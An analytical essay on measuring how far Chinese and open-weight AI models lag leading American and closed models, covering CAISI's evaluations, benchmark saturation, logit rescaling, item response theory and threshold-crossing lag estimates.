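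### Disputes about who chose the suite

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says the centre "likely has its own political agenda". It adds that the government's chart shows the gap widening, while the gap has stayed fairly steady on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a private firm's weighted average of benchmarks.

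CAISI responds that it committed to its suite in advance, so it could not have dropped tests on which V4 Pro did well. This addresses selection after the fact, but the choice of suite could still have favoured one side. The September evaluation had found DeepSeek's models furthest behind in software engineering and cybersecurity, so an evaluator could have guessed where the next model would struggle. But a government has obvious reasons to test hacking ability, and the May evaluation also reports V4 Pro's strong mathematics scores and low costs. DeepSeek also has an interest in the outcome, and it chose the benchmarks in its own report.

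Some outside experts had reached a similar estimate before the government published its own. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire and Jessica Brandt judged V4 consistent with an American lead of about seven months. This is only weak support for the government's estimate, because they compared DeepSeek's published results with existing estimates and ran no new tests.

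The domain weights are open to dispute, even if nobody chose them with a result in mind. Weighting the nine benchmarks equally, instead of the domains, cuts GPT-5.5's average lead over V4 Pro from 20 points to 14.4, and Opus 4.6's from 7.7 to 4.8. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) argues that analysts shouldn't select weights or benchmarks by hand. scaling01 is criticising the Artificial Analysis index, but the argument applies equally to giving each domain 20%. Fitting slopes, as Epoch AI does, leaves less to the analyst's judgement, although someone still has to choose the benchmarks.

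The suite also changes between evaluations. By July, CAISI had replaced ARC-AGI-2 with a second cybersecurity test in its main table, and its overall chart used 15 benchmarks. CAISI found GLM-5.2, from June 2026, similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months. The fall from eight months to six may partly reflect Chinese progress and partly the removal of a test on which V4 Pro had done badly.

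### One ability for every domain

All of these estimates assume that a single ability determines a model's chance of solving each task. If so, Opus 4.6, with three times V4 Pro's odds, should score higher on every benchmark, apart from noise. It scores lower on four of the nine, mostly by small margins, but by 5 points on OTIS-AIME 2025.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn that AI benchmark data often differ from the data from human test-takers for which the standard methods were designed. CAISI's data covered 35 models and at least 900 tasks, whereas a school exam might have thousands of pupils and a few dozen questions.

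In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) similarly objects that treating the gap as a single distance hides which capabilities the models cover. One remedy is to estimate a lag for each domain. In July, CAISI did this for cybersecurity with a separate statistical model and found GLM-5.2 about as capable as Opus 4.6, released in February. That puts GLM-5.2's cybersecurity lag at about four months, two months shorter than its overall lag.

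## What happens when both developers reach the ceiling

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 also gives scores for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On questions from the Stanford Math Tournament (SMT), GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Mythos Preview scored 95.0%. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%.

The table lists all nine tests in CAISI's results, with standard errors. The last column shows each gap divided by its standard error, assuming the two models' errors are independent. A gap with a value below about 2 could easily be due to chance.

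| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Score gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 95.0 ± 3.5 | −2.8 | −0.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 99.5 ± 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 92.9 ± 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95.5 ± 1.4 | 97.7 ± 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 83.0 ± 2.7 | 8.5 | 2.1 |
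| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 89.6 ± 1.4 | 14.3 | 5.9 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 65.6 ± 2.8 | 26.3 | 6.5 |
| ExploitBench (cybersecurity) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 35.8 | 25 |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 80.1 ± 2.5 | 38.4 | 7.5 |

On the four tests where both models score above 90%, the differences are within the noise. This is shared saturation, in which leader and follower are both so near the ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them. Mythos Preview is ahead on the other five tests, usually by a wide margin.

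GLM-5.2 may be better at mathematics than at hacking, which could explain some of the contrast. But the gap also differs between the two science tests, at 1.5 points on GPQA Diamond and 8.5 on FrontierScience. On FrontierScience, Mythos Preview has 1.7 times GLM-5.2's odds of success. If the same ratio held on GPQA Diamond, where Mythos Preview scored 92.9%, GLM-5.2 would score 88.7%, a gap of only 4.2 points. The measured gap is one standard error smaller. All three mathematics tests are saturated, so these results don't show whether GLM-5.2 is as good at mathematics as Mythos Preview or well behind.

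Near the ceiling, details of the set-up can also matter more than the choice of model. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that specifies the answer format. Without it, scores were 5 to 10% lower, more than any gap between the two models on those tests.

### A constant lag and a vanishing gap

A ceiling can close the gap in scores even when the follower's lag in months does not shrink. Suppose the leader's ability rises by 0.25 logits a month and the follower is always eight months behind. The follower's ability is then always 8 × 0.25 = 2 logits lower. If every question on the test has a difficulty of 0, a model with ability θ scores 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). The table starts in the month when the leader's ability is 0, and the error ratio is the follower's errors divided by the leader's.

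| Month | Leader | Follower | Score gap | Score ratio | Error ratio | True lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11.9% | 38 | 0.24 | 1.8 | 8 months |
| 8 | 88% | 50% | 38 | 0.57 | 4.2 | 8 months |
| 16 | 98.2% | 88% | 10 | 0.90 | 6.6 | 8 months |
| 24 | 99.75% | 98.2% | 1.55 | 0.98 | 7.3 | 8 months |

Between months 8 and 24, the gap in scores falls from 38 points to about 1.5. An analyst with only the scores might report that the follower had almost caught up, although it is still just as far behind in both time and ability.

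When θ is large, a model's error rate is approximately e^(−θ). The follower's error rate is therefore about e² = 7.4 times the leader's, and the gap between their scores is about 6.4 times the leader's error rate. With these numbers, the leader's error rate halves every 2.8 months, so the gap does too.

On a test of 200 questions, the difference between the two scores in month 24 has a standard error of 1.0 points. The gap of 1.55 points is less than two standard errors, and the follower would score at least as well as the leader in about one run in twelve. An 80% chance of detecting the gap would require roughly 650 questions in month 24, compared with about 20 in month 8.

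The gap between the developers' scores is also small near the floor. Eight months before the table begins, the leader would score 12% and the follower 2%, and eight months before that they would score 1.8% and 0.25%. As scores rise from the floor to the ceiling, a constant lag therefore produces a gap that starts near zero, grows, and shrinks back to zero. Neither the early growth nor the later decline is evidence that the lag has changed. When the AI Index for 2025 appeared, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, was close to its floor. The top score Stanford HAI reported was 8.8%, so no follower could be more than 8.8 points behind.

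### What happens to each measure

As both models approach 100%, the score gap goes to 0 and the score ratio goes to 1, whatever the true lag. The error ratio does better in theory, approaching 7.4 in the example, which is also the ratio of the two models' odds.

Near the ceiling, the developers make too few errors to reliably calculate the ratio of the follower's error rate to the leader's. On 200 questions in month 24, the follower would average three or four mistakes and the leader 0.5. In 61% of runs the leader would make none, which would make the ratio infinite. Wrong answer keys lower the measured ratio. If 2% of the keys are wrong, it is 1.7 in month 24 instead of 7.3.

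A lag measured from when the leader first reached the follower's score stays the same under any change of scale, but only if scores still rise with ability. Suppose the leader reached the ceiling 14 months ago and its later models have all scored within a point of one another. If the follower now scores slightly below the leader's first result at the ceiling, the estimated lag is a little over 14 months. With luck on one or two more questions, the follower can match the leader's latest record, and the estimate falls to almost zero.

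CAISI's results contain a similar case. Of the American models whose SMT scores it published, GPT-5.5 was the first to reach GLM-5.2's 97.8%, with 98.7% in April 2026. The lag on that test is therefore less than two months. If GPT-5.5 had scored one point lower, GLM-5.2 would have led.

### Why easy questions carry so little information

In item response theory, a question provides the most information about a model's ability when the model has an even chance of answering it correctly. If p is the chance of success, the information from one attempt is

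p × (1 − p).

A single attempt at a question gives little information about ability when the probability of success, p, is close to 1. The expected score changes with ability at a rate of p(1 − p), which is small near the ceiling. The variance of the result is also p(1 − p), so results become more predictable, which partly offsets the lower rate. Information is the square of the rate divided by the variance, which equals p(1 − p).

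A question's information is 0.25 when a model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and 0.0196 when the chance is 98%. A tester would therefore need about 13 questions at 98% to learn as much as from one at 50%.

With n such questions, the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 / √(n × p × (1 − p)). For 200 questions, that is 0.14 logits at a score of 50%, 0.51 at 98% and 1.4 at 99.75%. At a pace of 0.25 logits a month, these errors equal 0.6, 2 and nearly 6 months of progress. In the invented example, a lag estimated from the two abilities would have a standard error of one month in month 8 and about six months in month 24. For the same reason, METR's error ranges are very wide for models that complete most of its long tasks.

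### How many benchmarks are saturated

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks, most of which they found in developers' reports and widely cited papers. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below any ceiling, they call it stagnated. A stagnated benchmark may separate models again after a technical advance.

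Their saturation index compares the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best model's, s₅:

index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

SE is the standard error of the difference. The index is close to 1 when the difference is small compared with SE, and close to 0 when the difference is large. If the leader and follower from the earlier example were first and fifth on a 200-question test, the index would be 0.003 in month 8, 0.31 in month 16 and 0.84 in month 24.

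By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7), and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

That count depends on an unusual choice in the formula. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root when they calculate SE, so a test with 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. Suppose the best model scores 90% on such a test and the fifth-best scores 88%. The difference is 4.5 standard errors by the ordinary formula, so the models are clearly distinguishable. But the index is 0.82, which the team would class as high saturation.

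Using the full number of questions barely changed the ranking of benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation classes. The index is therefore safer for comparing benchmarks than for concluding that half of them are saturated. It also uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling instead of checking for one separately, so a benchmark on which five models clustered around 40% would get a high value too.

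The team then looked for properties that predict saturation. Age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors in a joint statistical model. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but this difference alone was not statistically significant. Larger tests had lower values on the saturation index, partly because the index depends on the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows.

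Several supposed safeguards made no reliable difference:

- Private tests were about as saturated as public ones, but the sample included only four private tests, so this is weak evidence.
- Tests with free-form answers did no better than multiple-choice tests (31 benchmarks against 28).
- Questions generated from templates did no worse than individually written ones.
- Multilingual tests looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

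Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. ARC-AGI, for instance, still separated the top models in these data. The designer of a new test would probably gain more from using many hard, expert-written questions than from keeping the questions secret.

### The American lead on MMLU and similar tests

The AI Index for 2025 reports that American models' lead over Chinese ones shrank sharply in one year on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects; MATH, a set of competition math problems; and HumanEval, a programming test.

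| Benchmark | US lead, end of 2023 | US lead, end of 2024 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 17.5 points | 0.3 points | 98% |
| MATH | 24.3 points | 1.6 points | 93% |
| HumanEval | 31.6 points | 3.7 points | 88% |
| MMMU | 13.5 points | 8.1 points | 40% |

Closed models' lead over open-weight models on MMLU fell just as sharply, from 15.9 points to 0.1. The same chapter of the AI Index describes MMLU and HumanEval as saturated.

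OpenAI's o1 models scored 92.3% on MMLU and 94.8% on MATH, but only 78.2% on MMMU. The lead over Chinese developers shrank least on MMMU, where the best models still had a lot of room to improve. A ceiling effect would produce this pattern, but Chinese developers may also have made less progress with images, which MMMU includes.

We can estimate how much of the change a ceiling could explain by holding the ratio of the two countries' odds of success constant. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in 2023. If we take that as the American score, the best Chinese model scored 68.9%, and the American odds were 2.9 times as high. With the same odds ratio and an American score of 92.3%, the lead at the end of 2024 would have been 11.6 points. The compression of scores near 100% therefore explains about a third of the decline in the lead.

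But MMLU has some faulty questions, so its practical ceiling is lower than 100%. If it is 93%, the same calculation predicts a lead of only 2.4 points, and the ceiling explains almost nine-tenths of the decline. The share it explains therefore depends mainly on where the ceiling is, which can't be determined from MMLU scores alone.

MMMU gives a more reliable estimate because neither country's score was near the ceiling. The American odds were 1.7 times the Chinese odds at the end of 2023 and 1.5 times at the end of 2024. If that ratio had stayed constant, the American lead would have shrunk from 13.5 points to 10.7, but it shrank to 8.1. About half of the decline therefore seems to be real catching up.

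Chinese models certainly improved, since the gap cannot vanish until the follower also reaches the ceiling. They also did well on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with fewer faulty questions and more answer options. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score, 84%, among the 15 models Stanford HAI listed, although the list did not include o1.

The lag on MMLU is much less certain than the 0.3-point gap suggests. If the best Chinese score at the end of 2024 was 92.0%, the lag was three months, because the first American model to reach that level was o1-preview in September. But Stanford HAI warns that developers' own MMLU scores can differ from independent results by as much as five points. If the Chinese score was five points too high, the true score was 87.0%. That is between the scores of GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-4o, which scored 88.0% in May 2024, so the lag would be between 7 and 21 months.

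### Ceilings in school tests

Like a school's pass rate, a benchmark score counts successes against a fixed standard. In the Shanker Institute's *Proficiency Rates And Achievement Gaps*, Matt Di Carlo used both pass rates and average scores to measure the mathematics gap between American fourth-graders from low-income families and other fourth-graders in 2009 and 2011. In about a quarter of states, the two measures led to conflicting conclusions about how the gap had changed, and in five states the gap grew by one measure and shrank by the other.

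However, ceilings don't distort every use of a test equally. Koedel and Betts (2010), in *Value Added to What?*, studied how ceilings affect estimates of a teacher's "value added", the amount by which pupils' scores exceed what their earlier results would predict. The estimates barely changed over a wide range of ceilings, and changed substantially only when the tests became similar to minimum-competency exams, which most pupils pass easily.

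This probably works for teachers because a class contains pupils of many abilities. If a few reach the top mark, the others' scores still provide information about the teacher. A comparison of two AI frontiers involves only the two best models, which are the first to reach any ceiling. A benchmark can therefore rank models well in general but be useless for comparing the leader with its closest rival.

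Resch and Isenberg (2014), in *How Do Test Scores at the Floor and Ceiling Affect Value-Added Estimates?*, found that pupils with the lowest possible score one year were usually at or near the bottom in other years. Such a score is good evidence that a pupil is weak, but it doesn't measure how weak. Similarly, a score at the ceiling shows that a model is strong, but not how strong.

### Stretching the scores with logits

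Converting scores to logits is the easiest remedy. In month 24 of the invented example, the leader's 99.75% becomes 6 and the follower's 98.2% becomes 4. The difference is 2 logits, or eight months at the leader's pace, which is the correct lag. In CAISI's results, the 0.9-point gap on OTIS-AIME and the 14.3-point gap on SWE-bench Verified are equivalent in logits, because Mythos Preview's odds of success are 2.8 times GLM-5.2's on both benchmarks.

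However, converting the scores to logits stretches their errors too, so the difference on OTIS-AIME is still only one standard error from zero. A perfect score has an infinite logit, so the method would fail in 61% of runs of the invented example.

Wrong answer keys distort the estimate even more. If 2% of the keys are wrong, the leader scores 97.8% in month 24 and the follower 96.2%, and the estimated lag falls from 8 months to 2.1. An analyst can recover the 8 months by first dividing both scores by the true ceiling of 98%, but dividing by 99% instead gives 3.3 months. Few benchmarks have had their answer keys checked carefully enough to establish the ceiling to within one point.

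### Linking easy and hard questions

Adding harder questions works better because it restores the missing information. Suppose that in month 24 the tester replaces half of the 200 questions with ones that the leader answers correctly half the time. The follower should get 12% of those right. If the tester knows how difficult every question is, the standard error of the estimated lag falls from about six months to 1.4 months.

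Hard questions also limit the damage from wrong answer keys. If 2 of the 100 easy questions have wrong keys, the leader's estimated ability falls by only 0.08 logits, or about a third of a month. If the test had only the easy questions, it would fall by 2.2 logits, or nine months.

In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI put problems from three mathematics competitions on a single difficulty scale. The easiest came from the AIME, an American high-school contest, and the hardest from the USA and International Mathematical Olympiads. People who know the competitions judged the difficulty, so the ratings did not depend on how well AI models had done.

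| Difficulty | Results for the best models in 2025 |
|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | Several models above 95% |
| 6 | GPT-5 best, with 69% |
| 7 | GPT-5 above 67%; experimental models solved all three on the 2025 International Olympiad |
| 8 | Experimental models solved both on the 2025 International Olympiad |
| 9 | No problem solved |

Problems up to level 5 were at the ceiling and those at level 9 were at the floor, so only levels 6 to 8 could separate the best models. Linking showed which problems were still informative, but there were only 13 (four at level 6, five at level 7 and four at level 8), too few for a precise comparison. GPT-5 solved every level-6 problem at least once in four attempts, so it missed a perfect score at that level only because it did not solve them every time.

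CAISI similarly links tests by keeping older benchmarks, such as MMLU-Pro and the hacking test Cybench, in the data it uses to estimate ability.

### Retiring tests

Saturated tests are more misleading in a simple average. GLM-5.2 averages 70.6% on CAISI's nine tests and Mythos Preview averages 84.5%, a gap of 13.9 points. Without the four tests on which both models score above 90%, the gap is 24.7 points. As more tests in a fixed set reach their ceilings, the average gap will shrink even if the trailing developer doesn't catch up.

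Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers decide in advance when to revise or retire a test. A rule that removes tests once the top models are indistinguishable would also remove tests on which the follower had truly caught up, so the remaining tests would exaggerate the gap. A rule based on the leader's score, such as dropping a test once the leader passes 95%, avoids most of this bias because it doesn't depend on the follower's score.

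However, a fixed threshold can miss a ceiling that is below it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists results from Z.ai's own tests in August 2026. On CyberGym, which involves finding flaws in source code, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, Claude Mythos 5 83.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 83.6%. On ExploitBench, they scored 54.4%, 78.0% and 76.5% respectively. CyberGym may have a practical ceiling near 85%, or GLM-5.3 may be as good as the other two at finding flaws and worse at exploiting them. To find out which, someone would have to check the tasks that all three models failed.

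A good test may also be retired because every leading model has mastered the skill it measures. A customer who needs only that skill can then ignore the gap between those models and choose the cheapest one.

### Choosing tests by era

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and use a new set of benchmarks for each. The first set includes GSM8K and HumanEval, and the third includes tests of software engineering and web research. On each benchmark, the era's best result counts as 100 and other results are scaled to it. A model's overall score is the average of these relative scores.

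The team measures how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that opened each era.

| Era | First closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1-405B | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |

The 17 months is inferred from the team's claim that the time has halved with each era. These times are lags at a single overall score. The closed models that opened the eras scored 78 or less out of 100, well below the best results of their eras, so shared saturation is less of a problem. A ceiling could still have affected the first era, because Stanford HAI counts GSM8K and HumanEval among the saturated tests. The gaps in points can't be compared between eras because they come from different tests. The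 first open-weight model was 35.8 points behind in the first era and 12.1 in the second.

The halving is based on only three observations, and the choice of starting model affects them. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the tests for the third era, but the team chose Opus 4.5 because experts regarded it as the first reliable agent. An open-weight model took 6 months to match GPT-5.2. The team also picked the eras in hindsight, starting each with a closed model that had jumped ahead, so the gap at the start of every era is partly a result of the method.

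Treating the best result on each test as 100 also changes the tests' weights. If the best model scores 40% on one test and 100% on another, each point on the first test counts two and a half times as much. That can change the month in which a follower catches up.

### Reporting "cannot tell"

Sometimes the most accurate result is a range or no estimate. Suppose it is month 40 in the invented example, and both models have scored above 99% on every recent run. The leader reached 98.2% in month 16, and the follower reached it in month 24. If the leader is still ahead, it passed the follower's present ability sometime between months 16 and 40, so the current lag could be anywhere from zero to 24 months.

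The test still gives a valid lag for the past. The follower reached 98.2% eight months after the leader, and later results don't change that. Measuring the lag at a score of 50% is even better, because the questions carry the most information there. With 200 questions, the error in each crossing date is about half a month, provided the developers release models often enough.

For GLM-5.2, this means reporting a separate result for each subject. CAISI's tests show it clearly behind Mythos Preview in software and cybersecurity, and probably behind in science. In mathematics, the three tests contain a total of 143 questions, and the two models average 97.3% and 97.4%. The lag in mathematics should be reported as "cannot tell", because reporting it as "zero" would mean treating the lack of hard questions as evidence that the follower had caught up.

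## Counting threshold crossings on 17 benchmarks

An analyst can measure the lag on each benchmark separately, which avoids having to choose weights for a combined index. Håvard Tveit Ihle (2026), who runs the WeirdML benchmark, did this in *How far behind are open models?*, a study on the forum LessWrong. Ihle's team collected about 110 lags from 17 benchmarks, mostly using Epoch AI's database. Open-weight models were eight to ten months behind closed models on private benchmarks, whose questions are not openly available, and four to six months behind on public ones. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since.

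### Starting and stopping the clock

The team set threshold scores on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points from 5% upwards. Ihle explains that they measured the time from when a closed model first crossed a threshold to when an open-weight model crossed it.

For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first model to cross several thresholds on various benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1 crossed several of the same thresholds when it came out on 20 January 2025, a lag of 130 days, or 4.3 months.

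If the same two models are the first to cross several thresholds on one benchmark, the team counts only one of those thresholds. Otherwise a single large jump, such as from 25% to 50%, could add five identical lags. The thresholds for METR's time horizons are in minutes instead of percentages. On ARC-AGI-2, the team set the thresholds closer together because several models had similar scores.

Rescaling a benchmark doesn't change the lag at any given score, but it changes which scores are 5 points apart, so the average over evenly spaced thresholds still depends slightly on the scale. Counting each pair of models only once limits this effect.

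### Lags that have not ended yet

R1 matched o1-preview in January 2025, 4.3 months after o1-preview came out in September 2024. This gap is the forward-looking lag for September and the backward-looking lag for January, so the choice of date moves the point by four months on a chart of lags over time.

This choice matters because some lags haven't ended yet. When a closed model has crossed a threshold and no open-weight model has, the final lag is unknown, but it must be at least as long as the time so far. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Leaving such cases out biases the average downward, since the longest lags are the most likely to be unfinished.

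Suppose the closed frontier crosses two new thresholds every month, and open-weight models always reach the first after 4 months and the second after 12. The true average lag is 8 months, but after three years, an analyst who averages all the completed lags gets 7.4 months. The table shows what happens when the analyst also plots a trend.

| Month of the record | Average lag, dated by the closed model's crossing | Average lag, dated by the open-weight model's crossing |
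|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 8 months | No data |
| 5 to 12 | 8 months | 4 months |
| 13 to 24 | 8 months | 8 months |
| 25 to 32 | 4 months | 8 months |
| 33 to 36 | No data | 8 months |

If each lag is dated by the closed model's release, the lag seems to halve in the third year, although the actual lag has not changed. Ihle's team avoids this by dating each lag by the open-weight model's release. Each lag then counts in the month it ends, however long ago it began, so the latest average is comparable with earlier ones.

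But the problem moves to the start of the record, where only short lags have had time to finish in months 5 to 12. Something similar can happen after a sudden advance by closed models. If o1-preview was the first model to cross a threshold, R1's lag there could be at most 4.3 months. Thresholds that R1 failed to cross were left out of the January 2025 average and entered the results, as longer lags, only when a later open-weight model crossed them. This delay could explain part of the low point in January 2025 and part of the rise after it.

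Survival analysis would be a better way to estimate the forward-looking lag because it can include the unfinished clocks. It treats a clock that has run for seven months so far as a lag of at least seven months instead of discarding it. Medical researchers use this method when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

### Why the average is longer than the lag on release day

One point on the team's chart puts Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, about ten months behind on ARC-AGI-2. A reader objected that closed models only a few months older had similar scores. Ihle agreed that the model itself was less than ten months behind, but it was also the first open-weight model to cross a lower threshold that closed models had passed ten months earlier.

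The method therefore measures how long each gap lasted before a new open-weight model closed it, including the wait for that model. Suppose closed models improve steadily and a new open-weight model comes out every six months, each matching the closed frontier of four months earlier. The highest threshold it crosses has a lag of four months, and the lowest has a lag of nearly ten, because the previous open-weight model just missed it. The average lag is seven months.

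Measuring the lag every day, as Epoch AI does, would give the same average, because the lag grows from four months to ten between releases. The result of four to six months on public benchmarks is close to Epoch AI's six months under its strict rule. The team also states that, on private benchmarks, the best open-weight models match closed models from eight to ten months earlier. This is best read as an average over time, and an open-weight model released on the day of the statement would probably be less far behind.

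This may explain some much shorter estimates. *How far behind is open-source AI?* also uses first crossings, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but measures one lag for each record-setting open-weight model, at that model's own score. It puts DeepSeek V4 Pro behind by 2.2 months and GLM-5.2 by 3.4 months. Both lags are measured on release day, so they include no waiting time.

### Public and private benchmarks

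The nine public benchmarks include GPQA Diamond, MMLU, Humanity's Last Exam and the programming test Terminal-Bench. The eight private ones are WeirdML, SimpleBench (a test of everyday reasoning), METR's time horizons, FictionLiveBench (a test on long stories), two sets of FrontierMath problems, ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2.

There are several possible reasons why the lag is almost twice as long on the private benchmarks.

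| Possible cause | Scores it distorts | Effect on the measured lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight developers train towards public tests | Open-weight models, public tests | Makes the public lag too short |
| Outside companies host open-weight models badly | Open-weight models, mainly private tests | Makes the private lag too long |
| OpenAI has access to most FrontierMath problems | OpenAI's models, private tests | Makes the private lag too long |
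| ARC-AGI questions pass through closed developers' own services | Closed models, private tests | Makes the private lag too long |

The true lag is closer to eight to ten months if the first cause explains most of the difference, and closer to four to six months if the others do.

Cloutier and colleagues point out that a developer can train a model towards a public test without leaked answers, by building practice tasks that closely mimic those in the benchmark. Ihle's team suspects that developers also do this to a lesser extent for private tests, because they train on the kinds of task that benchmarks tend to contain. Closed developers probably also have more varied data and more feedback from business customers. The team therefore speculates that the lag on real work is even longer than on private tests.

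The makers of a private test don't want to send their questions to a developer who might train on them. For Chinese open-weight models, Ihle's team, METR and Epoch AI use outside hosts, and Ihle's team uses ones that promise not to keep the data. Hosts can introduce bugs that lower a model's scores slightly and are hard to detect. Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-V3.2 both under the name of DeepSeek's own service and as run by the host Fireworks. Comparing such pairs on a public test would show how many points a model loses on an outside host. A tester with enough hardware could also download the weights and run the model without a host.

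OpenAI funded FrontierMath and ran its own tests of o3 and o3-mini on the benchmark. The ARC-AGI questions are "semi-private", meaning that nobody can download them, but testers send them to the developers' services during an evaluation. Developers of closed models receive the questions directly, whereas questions for an open-weight model go to the company hosting it. If either kind of access helped closed models cross a threshold early, the measured lag is too long. But such access affects only four of the eight private benchmarks. It can't explain the long lag on METR's tasks, where a November 2025 version of Kimi K2 was about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released eight months earlier.

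The two groups of benchmarks also test different skills. Ihle's team found that the lag was longest in reasoning, but all three reasoning benchmarks are private, so the data can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of subject. In his newsletter, Interconnects AI, Lambert cites WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2 as examples of tests that are unlike the ones developers train for and on which open-weight models are very far behind. If so, the unusual tasks may matter more than the secrecy. The government evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro also supports this, since the model was furthest behind GPT-5.5 on a hacking test whose tasks are public.

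A better comparison would use the public and private halves of the same benchmark, with questions of the same kind and difficulty. If the same host ran both halves and open-weight models did worse only on the private half, the likely cause would be training towards the public questions.

### Missing models and the AI that judged them

The date of a first crossing is correct only if someone tested the first model to cross the threshold. If the first closed model to cross was not tested, the recorded closed crossing is too late and the measured lag is too short. Missing the first open-weight model makes the lag too long, because the open-weight crossing is then recorded too late.

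The original GPT-4, from March 2023, could not handle long enough texts for WeirdML, so the lag on that benchmark is measured from the June version. By that measure, Llama 3.1-405B was about 13 months behind. TIME counts from the first version of GPT-4 and gives a lag of about 16 months.

Missing open-weight models are probably the larger problem for the private results. According to the same reader, when the study came out, METR had not published a test of a Chinese model since Kimi K2, and the latest Chinese model on the official ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard was Kimi K2.5. Ihle did not want to include CAISI's result for DeepSeek V4 Pro because CAISI used a different set-up, in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63%, compared with about 69% on the official leaderboard.

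With an official score of 40%, V4 Pro would have added lags of about five months at the thresholds closed models first crossed in November 2025, and eight or nine months at some lower thresholds. Ihle had expected V4 to shorten the lag more than it had so far, and thought scores like these could change the results. The private estimate for May 2026 is therefore provisional.

Some models had no recorded score on a benchmark, so Ihle's team had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, judge for each threshold whether the two recorded models were plausibly the first of their kind to cross. Claude rejected the threshold if an untested model would probably have changed the lag significantly. The team then reviewed these judgements and overruled some, each time accepting a threshold that Claude had rejected. Claude also wrote nearly all of the code and did most of the research on where the scores came from.

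This review could correct Opus 4.7's decisions where they were too strict, but it did not tighten those that were too lenient. The team published its data, code and reasons for each decision, so others can redo the calculation with a stricter rule. With about 110 lags spread over 17 benchmarks and three years, changing a few decisions could noticeably shift the curve in any one quarter.

### Self-reported scores

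Developers reported some of the 2023 and 2024 results themselves. They supplied about 70% of the scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and most of those on MMLU. They also gave their models different numbers of worked examples before the questions. Such differences can lengthen or shorten a lag, depending on which developer's model had the easier conditions.

Epoch AI's data included almost no Chinese open-weight models for Humanity's Last Exam, so the team added five scores by hand from public sources, including developers' own reports. Every open-weight crossing on this test comes from those five scores, so the measured lag is probably too short.

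The mix of benchmarks also changes over time. According to *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier Epoch AI analysis found lags from 6 months on GPQA Diamond to 20 months on MMLU. Both tests are public, yet their lags differ by more than the public and private averages do. As MMLU became too easy and newer tests replaced it, the average lag could have fallen even if open-weight developers were catching up no faster.

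### Luck in first crossings

The first model to cross a threshold is often one that scored a little above its true level. Suppose a model has a 48% chance of answering each question on a 100-question test correctly. It will reach 50% in about 38% of runs. If testers run five closed models and one open-weight model, all at this level, there is a 91% chance that at least one closed model crosses the threshold and a 38% chance that the open-weight model does.

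The luckiest of several closed models can therefore cross a threshold early, while a single open-weight model may not cross it until a later release, which increases the measured lag. Ihle's team calls this a winner's curse and notes that most benchmarks cover more closed models than open-weight ones. Averaging over repeated runs helps. Epoch AI runs each model 16 times on GPQA Diamond and 8 times on the hardest problems from MATH, and SimpleBench averages scores over five runs.

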